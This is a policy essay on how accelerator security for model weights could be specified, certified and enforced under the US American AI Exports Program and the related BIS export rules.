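The rules for applicants are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each package has to cover five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, accelerators, storage, cloud services and networks;
2. data pipelines and labeling systems;
3. AI models and systems;
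4. security measures for those models and systems;
5. applications for a field such as healthcare or agriculture.

Accelerators belong to the first layer and security to the fourth, so both can easily omit accelerator security. The consortium's lead company, or anchor member, must describe the measures that will secure "the provided software and AI systems" and name the American cybersecurity standards, or comparable frameworks, that those measures would meet. A company could do this without mentioning whether its chips encrypt the links between them.

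When Commerce reviews the security of a package, it considers how well the package fits the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53B (which sets the low, moderate and high baselines) or something comparable. It uses no fixed scoring formula, and no single factor has to be decisive. Commerce presumes that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States, but it set no such minimum for security. The AI Action Plan had suggested something firmer, calling for deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", according to *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS.

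An overlay would probably be the easiest form of accelerator standard for the program to use. Commerce already cites SP 800-53B, and overlays adapt the same catalog of controls, so Commerce could cite one without changing its criteria. By contrast, an interagency report like IR 8320E has no requirements that an applicant could claim to meet.

The standard would also have to work for foreign chips. In exceptional cases, Commerce may let a foreign company be the main hardware supplier in a package for its own country.

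### The program in late 2026

Companies submitted 78 applications in the first round, which closed on June 30, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On November 16, Commerce named the first 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, and the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies. The program is now called the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program.

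Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that US commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign customers from a "menu". Selected packages also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a license, a loan or a buyer. Salesforce's package runs on Hyperforce, its cloud architecture. A foreign ministry that bought the package would have to ask which accelerators Hyperforce runs on, because the name of a cloud service doesn't identify them.

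Commerce scheduled a second round to open on November 30 for consortia formed around a single deal. These consortia have to supply only the layers that their deal requires. A consortium that sells only hardware might therefore have no security layer to describe, so Commerce would have to ask about accelerator security under the first layer.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the program to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A security requirement could still improve such deals, but only if companies value the program's benefits enough to comply. A company that found the requirement too expensive could sell without the government's help, as long as it had any export license it needed.

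### From the application to the inspection

Suppose a consortium offers to run the 400 GB model from the earlier example for a group of hospitals abroad, on accelerators in a local operator's data center. Accelerator requirements could enter at four stages:

| Stage | What a standard could add | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A description of each accelerator under fixed headings, with test results | Commerce, on paper |
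| Export license | Minimum protections and a list of approved chips | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency |
| Contract | The same protections, a right to test them and a penalty for failure | The developer, the hospitals or an assessor they hire |
| Inspection | Signed evidence from every chip and a physical check of a sample | BIS or an independent assessor |

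Commerce aims to check an application for completeness within about two weeks and decide within 60 days after that. That gives reviewers time to read a description but not to test a chip, so someone else would have to supply the test results.

A license gives the government more leverage than the menu does. On November 23, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced that the department would authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centers that US companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical access, remote access and knowledge of customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement gives no technical details, but an accelerator standard would fit among those requirements.

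Even "remote access" needs a definition. Security engineers usually use the term for an administrator logging in to a machine from elsewhere. In the export rule that BIS issued in November 2026, it means a customer renting computing power from another country. BIS (2026) says the rule should prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

The new rule requires a license if an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data center providing a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's performance in these units is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits per operation. An H100 can do about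 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 H100s

This measures how much computing the restricted customers get, not how well the chips protect the weights. The rule also abolished the export classification for model weights, which came from a 2025 regulation that BIS had already decided not to enforce. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization too. Because that authorization approved particular data centers, it would have been a convenient place to add accelerator requirements. Without it, the developer of the 400 GB model has to rely more on its contract with the operator.

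Exporters must also keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Confidential computing hides customers' work from the operator, but the operator can still establish who owns each customer. Confidential computing would conflict with the requirement if BIS also wanted to know what customers were computing. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so companies can still ask it to clarify this.

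During an inspection, BIS could compare the identities of the chips in a data center with those on the license. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in the EnclaveX test, so checking 300,000 chips one after another would take about 100 hours, but an inspector could check many at once. The inspector would first have to disconnect the servers from outside networks. Otherwise, the operator could forward the inspector's request to a genuine chip in another building, much as TEE.fail used a GPU in another computer.

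Opening servers takes much longer, so the inspector can examine only a sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If someone had tampered with only 30 of the 300,000, the probability would be about 3%. Such inspections can catch widespread cheating, but they offer little protection against a spy who needs only the few servers that hold a particular model.

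### Two products called a "confidential accelerator"

Suppose two suppliers bid for the hospitals' contract. Both advertise "a confidential accelerator with hardware encryption and remote attestation", and both descriptions are true. The differences appear once the hospitals make both suppliers fill in the same six fields:

| Field | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker covered | An administrator of the host, but nobody who opens the server | Someone who probes the chip's memory, but not an administrator who can replace its firmware |
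| Memory encryption | None; a firewall keeps the host out of HBM | HBM encrypted with a key that the chip creates at each start |
| Link encryption | PCIe and the links between up to eight accelerators | PCIe only |
| Attested components | The virtual machine and each accelerator's firmware | The virtual machine only |
| Key location | The model owner's hardware security module, until an attested machine requests the key | The cloud operator's key service |
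| Test evidence | A published study by outside researchers, on the previous generation | The supplier's own statement |

Supplier A roughly resembles NVIDIA with its Blackwell GPUs. Supplier B is invented, although Amazon, like Supplier B, documents evidence for the virtual machine but not for its Trainium chips.

In A's advertisement, "encryption" means that the links between chips are encrypted, while in B's it means that the memory is. A's "attestation" covers the accelerators, but B's covers the CPU and not the accelerators. The 400 GB model needs at least five chips, so B's product would send patients' data between them over unencrypted links. An administrator could also load altered firmware onto B's accelerators without changing the evidence that the key broker receives.

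A smaller model might fit on one of B's chips, which would remove the problem with the links but not the one with the firmware. If the hospitals were mainly worried about a laboratory that could probe the memory of a running chip, A's unencrypted HBM would be the bigger problem. A buyer should therefore set a minimum for each field and reject any product that misses one. With a points system, B's strong memory encryption could offset its missing attestation in the total score, even though the encryption wouldn't stop the administrator.

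The fields also need defined answers. Otherwise, both suppliers might enter "customer-controlled key" under key location, since B's customer can have an account with the operator's key service. In its response to a British government consultation on secure AI infrastructure, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) describes two better arrangements. The model owner can keep the key in its own hardware security module and release it after attestation, or a TEE can generate the key and pass it to other trusted parties. RAND's conditions for SL4 call for a TEE-generated key, so a buyer aiming for that level needs to know which arrangement it is getting.

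Jang's December 2025 comment to Commerce connected accelerator security to three of the department's questions about the exports program: how to evaluate the parts of a package, what affects national security, and how to promote American technical standards abroad. A completed table like the one above would help with the first two questions, but it would help with the third only if foreign buyers and chip makers wanted to use the same fields.

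### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

NIST cannot order a cloud company to encrypt its links, so its guidance becomes binding only when someone with authority over the company, or a contract with it, requires it to follow the guidance. For example, "Each accelerator refuses firmware without a valid signature" is advice in an interagency report, but it could become an obligation by three routes.

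The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies to follow mandatory FIPS standards, including FIPS 200, which requires them to choose their controls from SP 800-53. The White House budget office also directs agencies to apply NIST's guidelines, normally within a year of publication for existing systems. Each agency still decides which overlays suit its systems, so an accelerator overlay might remain optional until the budget office or the agency required it.

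**FedRAMP** approves cloud services for federal use. Its baselines come from SP 800-53, and an independent assessor usually tests each service. If FedRAMP added the sentence on firmware to a baseline, every cloud company seeking approval at that level would have to comply. Many would probably use the same hardware for private customers, who would also benefit.

A buyer can make any NIST document binding by writing it into a contract. The Defense Department did this with SP 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on contractors' own systems. NIST published it in June 2015, and a contract clause required contractors to implement it by the end of 2017. But contractors mostly assessed themselves until the department began phasing in a certification program, CMMC, in November 2025. Independent assessment against an accelerator standard could easily be delayed too if the standard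 is published before there are test methods and assessors who know how to use them.

The first two routes do not bind a foreign hospital or its local data center. For exports, the obligation has to come from a license, a contract or the buyer's local law. The Confidential Computing Consortium says laws such as the EU AI Act already push buyers towards confidential computing, but ETSI's specification shows that European rules are only loosely connected to particular chips.

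### What existing certificates cover

Buyers already use certificates and outside reviews to judge hardware. Three schemes could contribute to an accelerator standard:

| Scheme | What the reviewers examine | What a successful result establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 validation | A cryptographic module with a defined boundary | The module uses approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys at one of four levels | Weights that leave the module after decryption |
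| Common Criteria certification | A product and the security claims in its written "security target" | An independent laboratory checked those claims to a stated depth | Any attack or component outside the claims |
| OCP S.A.F.E. review | A device's firmware, including its source code | An approved reviewer examined a particular version and reported the known problems | The silicon, and the server around the device |

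NIST runs the FIPS 140-3 validation program with Canada's cyber security agency. An accelerator maker could have the part of its chip that encrypts PCIe traffic validated. The certificate would be useful evidence for that part, but it wouldn't cover the whole chip, so a seller who wrote "FIPS-validated accelerator" would be claiming too much. Correct encryption can also fail to protect data, as when the TEE.fail attack succeeded even though Intel's CPUs computed AES correctly.

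More than 30 countries recognize Common Criteria certificates, which makes the scheme attractive for exports, although mutual recognition mostly covers the less demanding evaluations. It is also the most flexible of the three, because a group of experts can write a "protection profile", a common list of claims for one type of product. Without a profile, the vendor largely chooses which claims to put in its "security target". Supplier A could leave out physical attacks and still get a certificate. A high assurance level would mean that the laboratory examined the claims more deeply, but the product might not resist stronger attackers in every respect.

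The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data center hardware, runs a security review program called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). A vendor shows its source code to an approved reviewer, who publishes a short signed report with a hash of the firmware. These reports fit well with attestation, because a key broker could accept only firmware whose measurement matches a reviewed version. The program also addresses part of vendors' objection to disclosure, since the source code stays private.

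The H100 registers that stay readable in confidential mode show how the schemes differ. A FIPS 140-3 laboratory would probably ignore them if they were outside the cryptographic module. A S.A.F.E. reviewer might learn their purpose from the firmware. A Common Criteria laboratory would have to consider them if the security target included the claim that the host cannot read protected data.

None of the three certification schemes normally covers everything an accelerator needs to protect weights. Even if a vendor combined them, the links between accelerators and the evidence that a CPU and a GPU share a server might go untested. Common Criteria could in principle cover a whole accelerator if someone wrote a suitable protection profile. NIST could define the claims and tests for that profile, so vendors wouldn't have to start a fourth scheme from scratch.

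Patches are a problem for all three. A certificate applies to a particular version, and a patched version needs at least some new review. If a contract allowed only certified firmware, an operator might have to keep running a version with a known flaw until that review was finished. The contract should let the operator install an urgent patch at once, with the review to follow within a set time.

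### Objections to standardization

The technology may still be too new for fixed requirements. One written when NVIDIA could protect only one B200 at a time might have accepted protection of a single GPU as enough. But Commerce has authorized exports of the chips to Qatar through 2028, and an overlay that followed NIST's previous timetable would not arrive until 2029. The six fields could be ready much sooner, and changes in the technology would alter a supplier's answers more often than the questions. Binding minimums can follow where the technology is stable, beginning with signed firmware and a protected identity for each chip.

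A standard could also favor one company. Only NVIDIA among the major American vendors documents on-chip confidential computing, so a strict requirement today would in effect steer foreign buyers to its chips. Writing the requirement as an outcome would help other designs qualify later but wouldn't change who can meet it now. The government could reduce NVIDIA's advantage by requiring every supplier to complete the fields and applying the strict minimums only to the most valuable model weights. The remaining advantage seems acceptable if the difference in protection is real, and it might encourage competitors to catch up.

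The cost of evaluation is a weaker objection for large suppliers than for small ones. Commerce values the chips for Qatar at "tens of billions of dollars". If 300,000 chips cost $20 billion, each costs about $67,000. If a complete independent evaluation cost $5 million, it would add about $17 to the cost of each of those chips, but $2,500 per chip for a start-up that sold only 2,000. Accepting existing certificates for parts of the evaluation would help the start-up most.

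The loss of performance costs much more than the certificate. If confidential mode reduced throughput by 3%, roughly what Asad and Grunseid measured on eight B200s with tuned software and long answers, the buyer would need

300,000 / 0.97 − 300,000 ≈ 9,300

more chips to do the same work, at a cost of about $620 million. This is a good reason not to require confidential mode for every workload. A freely downloadable model that answers questions about public documents doesn't need it.

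Certificates can also make people careless. A buyer could trust a NIST label as readily as Intel's "UpToDate" status, which didn't prevent the TEE.fail attack. The Confidential Computing Consortium similarly criticizes the current use of contractual controls and cloud providers' certifications, which it calls "governance assurances" as opposed to cryptographic proof of what a machine is running.

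The consortium is right about the difference, but it overstates what attestation can do when it promises "cryptographic assurance of the correctness" of the trusted components, because a signature only identifies the version. Its members include companies that make and sell confidential computing products, so a buyer should not rely on its account alone. Certificates and attestation work best together, because a laboratory can examine whether a version deserves approval and attestation can show that the machine is running it. Each certificate should have an end date, and the issuer should withdraw it when a serious flaw appears, though some buyers will still look only at the label.

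The hardest objection to answer comes from foreign buyers who do not trust attestation controlled by American companies. If a hospital's service depends on a verifier run by Intel or NVIDIA, the US government could pressure the company to reject the hospital's machines. The vendor could also revoke a chip's certificate. In either case, the broker would not release the key the next time the server restarted, and the model would not load. The US government might consider this a useful way to enforce export rules, but the hospital would be relying on a service that a foreign government can switch off.

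In its response to the British government, the consortium presents attestation as a way to strengthen the country's sovereignty. It also proposes confidential computing as a form of digital rights management, in which the model owner decides where the model may run. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two uses benefit different parties. A British developer can use the technology to stop an American cloud company from accessing its model, but an American developer can also use it to keep control of a model that a British hospital depends on.

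Buyers can reduce their dependence on the vendor by running their own verifier with saved copies of the vendor's certificates and reference values. The hospital can run its own key broker for patients' data while the developer runs a separate one for the weights. The hospital could also ask for evidence from a second, independent root of trust, as Apple does. The contract can state who may revoke a chip, for what reasons and with how much notice, although a vendor would still have to obey its own government's orders.

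Even with all these measures, a buyer must still trust the chip's maker, which could, for example, keep copies of the chips' identity keys. A buyer that cannot accept this has to find a supplier in a country it trusts more or keep its most sensitive data off the system. Requiring American verifiers in export contracts would probably push some buyers towards non-American suppliers, which would defeat the purpose of the exports program.
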